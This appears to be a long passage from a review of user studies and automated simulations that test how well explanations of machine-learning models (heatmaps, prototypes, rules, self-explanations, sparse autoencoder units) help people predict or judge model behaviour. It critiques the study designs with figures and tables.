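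The score, called utility, is the accuracy of people trained with explanations divided by the accuracy of people trained without them, so a value of 1 means the explanations made no difference. With Grad-CAM, for example, average accuracy over the three tests of wolf and husky pictures was 82.5%, compared with 61.6% without heatmaps, which gives a utility of 82.5/61.6 = 1.34.

The study used three pairs of classes. The wolf and husky classifier relied on the background, as in the LIME experiment, but here participants had to predict its output instead of saying whether they trusted it. The second classifier distinguished leaves from two plant families that lay people cannot tell apart by shape. The third, a standard network trained on ImageNet, often confused kit foxes with red foxes. Half of the classifiers' predictions for the wolf and fox pairs were wrong, so participants could not succeed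 by naming the animal. About 30 crowdworkers per condition passed the screening for each pair. An asterisk marks methods that were significantly better than showing no heatmaps.

| | Wolf or husky | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visually striking areas (control) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
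| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Heatmaps can teach people something that they later apply without help. For the wolf images, three methods had a significant effect, and the irrelevant maps did not help. For the fox images, no method had a utility above 1, so a large benefit is unlikely.

SmoothGrad averages the gradients of several noisy copies of an image. Colin and colleagues call it the most useful method, and it was the only one with a significant effect on two datasets. But the gap of 0.03 between SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM on the leaves is too small to matter, and Grad-CAM did noticeably better on the wolves. A developer looking for a bias towards backgrounds would have good reason to choose Grad-CAM.

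An automatic measure of faithfulness, based on deleting the most important pixels, did not predict utility. For the wolves and the leaves, some of the least useful methods were among the most faithful by this measure. Colin and colleagues therefore suspect that heatmaps fail on the foxes for a reason other than low faithfulness, namely that they show which part of an image the classifier uses but not which feature of that part matters. Someone who learns that a fox's ears matter still does not know whether pointed or rounded ears count towards "kit fox". In the wolf pictures, a highlighted patch of snow is enough to show people what the classifier uses.

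To test this idea, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes look. The heatmaps were less useful when the regions were more similar. The idea is convincing for the foxes, but the correlation supports it only weakly because the data come from just three pairs of classes. Any other property that sets the foxes apart, such as a classifier that is harder to predict, would also correlate with utility.

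In a later thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) looks back on these experiments and concludes that attribution methods are enough to identify biases in simple cases but are ineffective in complex ones. Fel went on to develop methods that explain a network by extracting the visual concepts it uses.

### Three questions about a restaurant recommendation

In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?*, Waterschoot, Yera Toledo and colleagues (2025) reported each of their tests of understanding separately, whereas researchers often average such tests into one score. Their 271 participants saw how five friends had rated ten restaurants, and which one a program recommended for the group. The program followed one of three rules: choose the restaurant with the highest total rating, the highest minimum rating, or the most ratings above 3. Participants got a sentence explaining the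 rule, the sentence and a bar chart, or no explanation.

After six practice rounds, participants answered six questions. In two they predicted a recommendation, in two they chose a change that would alter a recommendation, and in two they judged whether a given recommendation was correct.

| | Predict | Change | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 73% | 52% | 82% |
| Text | 81% | 54% | 91% |
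| Text and chart | 74% | 53% | 84% |

Waterschoot and colleagues conclude that the tasks give different results and that researchers should use several of them. Part of the difference is an artefact of the number of possible answers, which was two for the judging questions and at least four for the others. If people who didn't know the answer guessed at random among four options when predicting and two when judging, then 64% knew the answer in both tasks without explanations. For the questions about changes, the share is only 36%, so those really were harder. Participants also spent nearly two minutes on each of these questions, about twice as long as on a prediction, probably because they had to work out the recommendation several times.

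The explanations had no significant effect on overall accuracy on the six questions, or on how well people felt they understood the program. The rules are simple, and people without explanations could apparently work them out from the ratings and past recommendations. The choice of rule affected accuracy more than the explanations did, and participants were more accurate with the rule about lowest ratings than with the one that counts ratings above 3.

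### Rules and weights

In *Rules or Weights?*, a more demanding study, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) compared two ways of summarising a whole model. They trained neural networks to classify wines by quality and mushrooms by edibility from six attributes, then approximated each network with a decision tree ("rules") and with a linear formula that multiplies each attribute by a number and adds up the results ("weights"). Both approximations agreed with the network on 90% of the test items. Each of the 340 participants worked with rules, weights or a mixture of the two.

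Participants first made 40 forward predictions, with feedback. In 40 further trials, they changed one attribute to try to flip the network's prediction, which is close to Doshi-Velez and Kim's original version of counterfactual simulation. Participants could see the explanation in some trials and had to rely on memory in others. Bin Rawshan and colleagues called the classes "Type 1" and "Type 2" to stop people from using what they know about mushrooms. This serves the same purpose as balancing right and wrong predictions.

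In forward simulation, rules worked well as long as people could see them. Accuracy was 78.7% for mushrooms and 74.8% for wine with the tree visible, but 63.9% for both without it. With weights, seeing the formula made no significant difference. Accuracy was higher with rules than with weights for mushrooms when the explanations were visible (78.7% versus 65.6%), but higher with weights for wine when the explanations were not visible (72.3% versus 63.9%).

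Someone who follows the tree correctly gets 90% of the answers right without learning anything about the network. In a preliminary study with 24 students, one participant, working from memory, used a threshold of 0.56 instead of the tree's 0.72. People who used weights often kept only a rough idea of which attributes counted for which class, which was easier to remember. Testing people only with the explanations in front of them would therefore have overstated how much they learn from rules, which supports Hase and Bansal's decision to take explanations away.

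Results differed again in counterfactual trials. For wine, participants succeeded in 43.6% of trials with weights and 26.8% with rules, while for mushrooms there was no significant difference. Bin Rawshan and colleagues conclude that counterfactual tasks are harder than forward ones, and the students' accounts support this. Many found it too hard to work backwards from the formula without seeing it, and some repeated a change they had made before. The percentages alone do not prove the conclusion, since guessing gives 50% in a forward trial and probably much less when people have to choose both an attribute and a new value.

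Every group in the study saw explanations at some point, so the study compares rules with weights but does not show whether either is better than practice with feedback alone.

### Programs in place of participants

Simulation tests with people are slow and expensive, so several teams have tried to replace the participants with software. The results depend a good deal on the kind of software.

In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) train a small machine-learning model on the information a participant in a user study would see. If this model can do the task with one kind of explanation but not with another, the first contains more usable information. They propose using the method to choose which explanations to include in a user study, not to replace the study.

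Chen and colleagues' programs ranked methods in the same order as people did in the main comparisons. On the income records, a program trained on 16 examples predicted the classifier's output with 94% accuracy using LIME explanations, 89% using Anchor and 82% without explanations. Chen and colleagues compare these figures with Hase and Bansal's results for people, which were 82%, 76% and 71% respectively.

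This agreement is weaker than it looks. The programs received an explanation of the same input they had to predict. Hase and Bansal designed their forward test to avoid this. LIME's weights nearly add up to the prediction, so a program can succeed by adding them. The human figures also combine the forward and counterfactual tests, although Chen and colleagues present them as forward simulation.

Their own experiments with crowdworkers provide better evidence. In one task, people had to say whether a model's output would rise if a given attribute increased. In another, they had to detect whether the training data contained an error that replaced people's real ages with the average age. Each condition had 20 participants.

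| | Effect of an increase, people | Effect of an increase, program | Data error, people | Data error, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 69% | 99.7% | 48% | 76% |
| SHAP | 41% | 65% | 67% | 100% |
| Generalised additive model | 46% | 64% | 64% | 100% |
| No explanation | 49% | 60% | 41% | 67% |

(The program figures are for the largest amount of training data. A generalised additive model adds up a separate curve for each attribute.) The large differences were the same for people and programs, with LIME far ahead in one task and well behind in the other. But the programs were much more accurate than the people, who did no better than guessing in several conditions where the programs scored above 60%. People may fail to find the answer in an explanation even when a program's success shows that it is there.

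Bin Rawshan and colleagues built their simulated participant from psychological theory. It simulates forgetting and errors, and chooses between strategies by weighing likely success against time. Its average accuracy in each forward condition was typically within two percentage points of the real participants' average. However, they had fitted it to each participant's answers, so this close match does not show that it could predict the results of a new study. They recommend it for forming hypotheses and finding likely misunderstandings, and say that studies with real users remain essential.

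### Language models as predictors

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) compared attributions put into words with explanations that language models gave of their own answers. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, made the predictions, and no people took part. It saw a passage, a question, the explained model's answer, and a second question about the same passage. It then had to predict the explained model's answer to the second question, with and without an explanation of the first answer. For Llama-3-8B, one of three explained models, the table shows how many percentage points each type of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

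| Explanation | Gain |
|---|---|
| Most important sentence | 16.9 |
| Most important sentence and words | 8.9 |
| Most important words | −0.3 |
| Attribution rewritten in fluent English | 1.7 |
| Justification given after the answer | 3.2 |
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 24.0 |

The step-by-step reasoning also helped most for the other two models, and when DeepSeek-R1 became the predictor for Llama's answers. But much of the benefit was not specific to the model that produced the reasoning. When GPT-5-mini used Llama's reasoning to predict the other models' answers, the gain averaged 18.2 points, about three quarters of the gain for Llama. The reasoning apparently helps mainly because it contains facts about the passage. In one successful case, it included an explicit statement that the passage did not mention the office that the second question was about.

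Hong and Roth acknowledge that it is an open question how closely a language model's predictions match human understanding. The ranking in the table is therefore evidence about what helps GPT-5-mini, but people might well react differently to a list of isolated words or a long chain of reasoning.

In January, the same two researchers had asked both people and language models to predict how a model would answer a follow-up to a yes-or-no question (Hong and Roth, 2026, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*). Explanations improved the predictions of people and language models alike. The average gain was about 31 percentage points for the weaker of the two language models making predictions and 15 for the stronger one, which already predicted better without explanations. The measured value of an explanation can therefore depend on how well the predictor does without it.

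Those gains may also be overstated. On one type of follow-up question, the weaker language model was right only 40.5% of the time without explanations, below the 50% expected from random guessing. This was possible because the language models, unlike the human participants, could decline to guess. Some of the improvement may therefore come only from the models answering more often once they had an explanation. Hase and Bansal prevented this kind of distortion by requiring an answer to every question.

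Language models also bring their own knowledge to the task. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked several of them to predict the outputs of text classifiers. Half of the classifiers' predictions were wrong, so a language model that labelled every text correctly would have scored 50%. On several datasets, however, a language model scored above 70% when it was given only the task and the class names. The classifier's correct predictions could contribute at most 50 points, so to reach 70% the language model had to match at least 40% of the classifier's errors. It had seen no examples of the classifier's behaviour, so it must have made many of the same mistakes independently.

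Balancing right and wrong predictions is therefore not a complete safeguard, and the same may be true in tests with people. Hase and Bansal's participants correctly predicted the model's output about 70% of the time in the forward test before they saw any explanations. Some of that accuracy may reflect what they had learned from the examples, and some may come from texts like the kitchen tool review, which most readers and most classifiers would get "wrong" in the same way.

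Explanations added little to the language models' scores. On one set of film reviews, the language models' answers matched the correct labels almost perfectly whatever explanations they received, which suggests that they were classifying the reviews instead of predicting the classifier's answers. Telling them explicitly to simulate the classifier generally lowered their scores. Explanations helped most where the classification was difficult, as with posts that expressed either anger or annoyance. Poché and colleagues point out that this pattern does not prove the language models ignored the explanations.

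An earlier team, also led by Poché, had tried to prevent such shortcuts by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_1". Poché and colleagues later showed a problem with this by inventing an explanation that only names the predicted class, so that a language model learns that "Class_0" means "surgeon". This explanation contains no information about how the classifier works, yet it beat every real method they compared it with, because a language model that knows what the labels mean can classify the texts itself. They recommend including such an explanation as a baseline whenever class names are hidden, using more inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and repeating the test with several language models.

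## Testing image explanations on several tasks

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) created *HIVE*, a set of tests for explanations of image classifiers. They left out class names because these can reveal the answer to people as well as to language models. They wanted to compare very different kinds of explanation, such as heatmaps and matched pictures, so they designed two tasks that work with any of them. They tested 950 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 50 in each of 19 studies.

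### Heatmaps and prototypes

Kim and colleagues tested four methods, three of which are classifiers designed to explain themselves.

- Grad-CAM draws heatmaps for an ordinary trained network.
- BagNet is a classifier that collects evidence from small regions of the image. It makes a heatmap for every class, adds up the values in each, and predicts the class with the highest total.
- ProtoPNet compares regions of the image with prototypes, which are patches of training photographs that it treats as typical of a class. It scores how similar each region is to a prototype and predicts the class with the highest weighted sum.
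- ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. At each step it checks whether the image contains something similar to a prototype, and the answers lead to a class.

All four methods explained classifiers of bird photographs from a standard collection with 200 species. Grad-CAM and BagNet also explained classifiers of everyday objects from ImageNet.

The prototype explanations were too complicated to show in full. ProtoPNet's explanation of a single prediction contains ten prototypes, each with its source photograph, a heatmap, a similarity score and a weight. Kim and colleagues showed only the prototypes and the matching regions, in random order. ProtoTree has 511 decision nodes, which overwhelmed people in pilot studies. In the final version, participants saw the model's path up to the last two decisions. In one task they then made those two decisions themselves, which led to one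 of four classes.

Each method explained a different classifier, and the classifiers' accuracy on the bird images ranged from 74.2% for BagNet to 81.7% for ProtoTree. Differences between methods in these studies may therefore come partly from the classifiers.

### The agreement and distinction tasks

In the agreement task, participants see one image with the explanation of one prediction. They rate the prediction on a four-point scale from "confident prediction is incorrect" to "confident prediction is correct". Each person judged ten images, five of which the model had classified correctly.

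In the distinction task, participants see four explanations of the same image, each for a different class, and pick the one for the correct class. The four classes were the model's highest-scoring ones when its prediction was right, and its top three plus the true class when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues tested the prototype methods in this task only on correctly classified images. Participants in the ProtoPNet study judged only four images each, yet the study took them about twice as long as the heatmap studies took.

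Participants did not see the names of the predicted or true classes. With the names, they could have judged the ImageNet predictions without the explanations, since anyone can see whether a picture shows a dog or a lorry. The bird images were a further safeguard because few people can tell 200 species apart. Without names, a control group that saw no explanations would have had to guess, so Kim and colleagues compared the results with chance, which is 50% for the agreement task and 25% for the distinction task.

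### Accepting wrong predictions

| | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% |

People accepted most predictions, whether right or wrong. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias and conclude that explanations create trust even in wrong predictions. As in Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's uncertain cases, the gap between the two columns measures how well people told right predictions from wrong ones. For Grad-CAM on birds, the gap was 5.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about ±9 if the two scores are independent.

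I would expect some of this from the design alone, because participants can't use a heatmap over a bird's head to judge whether the prediction is right if they don't know which species the model predicted.

 

In their supplementary material for *HIVE*, Kim and colleagues report a version of the task that supplies this information. Participants who judged heatmaps also saw three example photographs of the predicted class. With Grad-CAM on birds, they accepted 83.2% of right predictions and 63.2% of wrong ones, so the gap grew from 5 points to 20. With BagNet it grew from 18 to 28. ProtoPNet's gap in the table is also about 20 points, and its explanations always include training photographs. Its apparent advantage over Grad-CAM may therefore come from the photographs rather than from how it classifies images. The main finding still holds, because participants who saw the examples accepted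 more than half of the wrong predictions.

It is harder to tell whether the explanations caused this trust. Someone who assumes that AI is usually right would accept most predictions without any heatmap, and no group saw random heatmaps, the image equivalent of Lai and Tan's random highlights. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) had a better control in an earlier experiment, reported in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*. They asked 320 lay people whether a classifier's label for an image was correct. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence, and most also saw an explanation. The table shows the share of correct answers in four of the five conditions.

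| | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Heatmap of the most striking object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Grad-CAM made practically no difference and did no better than a heatmap that ignores the classifier. Similar images helped participants with everyday objects but hurt their performance with dogs, probably because lay people cannot tell closely related breeds apart. Nguyen and colleagues also report that participants who saw explanations tended to accept more predictions, except those who saw the heatmap of the most striking object. This supports Kim and colleagues' claim that explanations create trust, though Nguyen and colleagues' participants knew the class names.

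### Choosing among four explanations

For the two heatmap methods, Kim and colleagues also asked which of the four classes the model had predicted. These are the results for birds.

| | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the correct class, model right | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |
| Found the correct class, model wrong | 26.4% | 32.0% | – | – |
| Found the model's choice, model right | 69.2% | 50.4% | – | – |
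| Found the model's choice, model wrong | 53.6% | 30.0% | – | – |

Grad-CAM had one of the smallest gaps in the agreement task, but it was clearly the best method in this task when the model was right. The agreement task could not have revealed this strength because participants saw each heatmap without those for the other classes. In this task, they saw the heatmaps side by side, and the one for the predicted class often stood out. They also had to choose one option, so they could not accept everything.

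When the model was wrong, people who saw Grad-CAM identified the correct class no more often than chance. But they identified the model's choice more than half the time, so the heatmaps gave them some information about what the classifier had decided but almost no help in judging whether it was right. A faithful explanation of a wrong prediction points to the wrong class, so this is not necessarily a fault in Grad-CAM. Participants need knowledge of their own to notice the error, and Kim and colleagues had deliberately removed it by hiding the names and using birds. A bird expert with the same heatmaps might do much better.

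BagNet predicts the class with the most evidence, and Kim and colleagues coloured the four heatmaps on a common scale, so participants only had to pick the reddest one to find the model's choice. They did this half the time when the model was right and 30% of the time when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues conclude that, to human viewers, BagNet's heatmaps for the leading classes look too similar. In the agreement task, where participants did not have to compare heatmaps, BagNet had looked better than Grad-CAM on the same birds.

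When the model was right on ImageNet, people found the correct class 51.2% of the time with Grad-CAM and 38.4% with BagNet. ImageNet photographs may contain several objects, so Kim and colleagues repeated these studies showing the name of the true class. Accuracy fell slightly, to 49.2% and 34.8%. Kim and colleagues suggest that the name led people to favour heatmaps that cover the object neatly, but both drops are well within the margin of error of about ±11 points.

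Participants' opinions were more favourable than their results. They rated their understanding of the methods between "fair" and "good", and lowered the rating slightly after learning their scores. They said they would switch to a model without explanations if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses such as driving.

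### Heatmaps that cover the object

Researchers often score heatmaps automatically by how well they locate the object in the picture. The pointing game, for example, counts a heatmap as correct if its strongest point lies inside an outline or box that a person drew around the object. Another common score measures how much the highlighted area overlaps the outlined area.

Kim and colleagues calculated three such scores for the Grad-CAM heatmaps in their studies. In the agreement task, the scores were almost uncorrelated with people's confidence in the prediction, and in the distinction task, the scores had no meaningful relationship with people's choices.

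A possible reason is that heatmaps for different classes often highlight the same object. For correctly classified ImageNet pictures, the strongest point fell on the object in 95% of heatmaps for the predicted class and 93% of those for the runner-up. The average overlap was 0.60 for both. A heatmap can therefore locate a dog perfectly even when it explains the score for the wrong breed. The difference was larger for birds, with 92% for the predicted class and 74% for the runner-up.

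Nguyen and colleagues found similarly weak links with accuracy in their yes-or-no task. The correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and from −0.12 to 0.07 for Grad-CAM on dogs and for another heatmap method on both collections. A correlation of 0.22 corresponds to only about 5% of the variation. They used only images that the classifier had labelled correctly, so their result does not show whether the scores could help predict when people will notice the classifier's mistakes.

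### Objections from prototype research

In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) criticise HIVE for relying on fine-grained ratings of vague concepts that people may interpret differently. They also object that Kim and colleagues sorted the prototypes by class and hid the similarity scores, although ProtoPNet uses these scores to classify images.

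The objection to ratings matters little for HIVE's main results. Whether a participant accepted a prediction depends only on which half of the four-point scale they chose, and the distinction task has no scale. The objection matters more for another question, in which participants rated how similar each prototype was to the matching region of the image. For ProtoTree, these ratings correlated at only 0.06 with the model's own scores. For ProtoPNet, Kim and colleagues compared ranks and found correlations of −0.25 and −0.52, where a negative value means agreement. Neither was significant, but the p-values correspond to only about ten data points, so the stronger correlation could well reflect real agreement.

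Davoodi and colleagues asked a simpler question that needed no rating scale. Their participants saw two pairs of marked regions, each a prototype and its match, and said which pair showed similar things, or answered "both" or "none". They judged 40.4% of ProtoPNet's matches and 35.0% of ProtoTree's to be similar. The best of the seven methods reached only 43.0%. These results support Kim and colleagues' conclusion that the models' measure of similarity differs from people's.

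In a forced-choice version without the options "both" and "none", ProtoPNet won 64.5% of its comparisons and came second. That result alone would have made its matches look good.

The objection about hidden scores is more serious. Davoodi and colleagues showed people the scores and asked them to guess the model's decision. Participants saw the ten most strongly activated prototypes for an image, the relative strength of each match, and a number in place of each class name. They guessed ProtoPNet's decision correctly 96.0% of the time, far above the 54.5% in HIVE. HIVE used only correct predictions, so the right answer there was also the model's choice.

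However, participants could get this score without looking at the pictures. Davoodi and colleagues told them that the AI bases its decision on how similar and how frequent the prototypes are, so they could often answer by checking which class number was most common near the top. The researchers had also kept only images for which the ten prototypes alone led to the model's original decision. For ProtoPool, which shares prototypes between classes, only 12% of decisions on birds met this condition, and participants guessed only 48.8% of its decisions correctly across the remaining images.

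The two results for ProtoPNet are compatible. People can follow its arithmetic when they see the scores, but often reach a different answer when they have to judge the similarities themselves. A developer who wants to know whether users can check the model's reasoning needs the second result, because users who trust the scores have not checked the similarities behind them.

Davoodi and colleagues accept HIVE's tasks for ProtoTree because the tasks follow the model's own tree structure, and they add that Kim and colleagues found this structure interpretable. That reading is generous, because participants did not significantly beat chance in the agreement task with ProtoTree itself. They did answer 86.5% of questions correctly about a simple tree that sorts fruit, but Kim and colleagues used that tree as a warm-up.

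Later studies borrow from both designs. *ProtoSSL* (2026) adapts Davoodi and colleagues' questions to heart traces, asking which of two prototypes is the better example of a diagnosis and whether each is a good one. *InfoDisent* (2024) and *EPIC* (2025) ask people how confident they are in a prediction and have them identify the model's choice from explanations for the two leading classes. *EPIC* reports that people recognized 61.1% of correct bird predictions as correct, compared with 73.2% for ProtoPNet in HIVE. This comparison means little without the figures for wrong predictions, because a method can score well on correct ones by making people accept every prediction.

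### Recognising an object and preferring a heatmap

Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) combined a task with a preference survey in *MorphoSHAP*. Their method divides a picture into connected shapes of different sizes, such as circles or long thin strips, and uses SHAP to estimate how much each shape contributed to the prediction. They compared it with Grad-CAM and with two other versions of SHAP, ShapBPT and PartitionSHAP, which divide the picture into regions.

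Each participant saw 20 ImageNet pictures, five for each method. With most of the picture hidden, participants first saw a heatmap and the part that the method ranked as most important, and chose the object from four classes or answered "Not sure". The visible area was the same size for every method, so no method had the advantage of revealing more. Participants then saw the whole picture, its correct label and all four heatmaps, and chose the one or two that gave the clearest and most accurate explanation.

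| | Object identified | Preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 91.7% | 15.2% |
| MorphoSHAP | 89.7% | 60.1% |
| ShapBPT | 85.6% | 24.6% |
| PartitionSHAP | 81.6% | – |

Grad-CAM ranked first in the identification task but last in preference among the three methods with a reported preference share. With about 240 trials per method, its two-point lead over MorphoSHAP is within the margin of error. The large difference in preference therefore came with no measurable difference in how well people recognised the object.

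The instructions may partly explain the preference, because they told participants to avoid heatmaps so broad that they became uninformative. Grad-CAM's heatmaps are usually diffuse, while MorphoSHAP's follow the outlines of shapes. In the identification task, the equal areas removed Grad-CAM's disadvantage.

Prabhakaran and colleagues call the identification task forward simulation, but participants had to name the object in the picture, not predict the model's output. An explanation can therefore score well by showing recognisable parts of the picture, whether or not the classifier used them, much as one can score well on Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's Task 2 by showing recognisable words.

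The paper gives the number of participants as 43 in one place and 42 in another. It also reports 976 trials, although 43 people with 20 pictures each would produce only 860. It presents MorphoSHAP's median decision time of 6.78 seconds, the shortest of the four, as a sign of low mental effort, but its statistical test showed no significant difference in time.

### Naming what an internal unit detects

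Heatmaps and prototypes explain individual predictions. Other researchers try to explain the parts of a network, which is difficult because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate them. It converts the numbers inside the original network into a much longer list, in which only a few entries are active at a time, and learns to reconstruct the original numbers from that list. In the basic version, it calculates

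z = σ(W(e − b) + c) and ê = Dz + b,

where e is the list of numbers from the original network, z is the longer list, and ê is the reconstruction. W, D, b and c are learned, and σ is a function that helps keep most entries of z at or near zero. Researchers hope that each entry, or unit, will stand for one thing that people can recognise, but nothing in the training guarantees this.

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested two such units with people in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. The units came from an autoencoder that turned the 384 numbers for each patch of a bird photograph into 12,288, of which about 100 were active at a time. One unit responded to branches and the other to water.

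For each unit, participants saw five photographs that activated it strongly. A grid divided each photograph into 16 squares, and a score of 0, 1 or 2 in each square showed how strongly the unit responded there. Participants described in their own words what the unit detected. They then predicted the score for each square in ten new photographs, five that activated the unit strongly and five chosen at random. Chiaburu and colleagues measured success by the correlation between predicted and actual scores.

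Most people recognised the branches and the water, but their predictions were only moderately accurate, with average correlations of 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water. Someone can therefore name a unit correctly without knowing exactly when it responds, and the naming task alone would not have shown this. More detailed descriptions seemed to help. The unit did not respond in six of the photographs, and the seven participants who recognised all or almost all of these had described the concepts more precisely than the others.

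The study was very small. Of 21 participants, Chiaburu and colleagues kept 16 and excluded the rest because their descriptions were missing or too vague, such as "an object part". Excluding vague descriptions may have made the units look easier to understand, since some participants may have been vague because they could not recognise what a unit detected. Results for two of 12,288 units are also weak evidence about the others, especially as both were among the most strongly activated. Even at this size, the survey took participants 25 minutes on average.

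Chiaburu and colleagues ran the survey mainly to check whether a language model could replace people. The model, Gemma, was given written descriptions of the squares rather than the squares themselves, and predicted the scores better than the participants did, with correlations of 0.66 for branches and 0.88 for water. Across the 14 photographs in which the unit responded, the model's success correlated with people's at 0.62. The 95% interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87, so how easy a photograph is for the model may be strongly or only weakly related to how easy it is for people.
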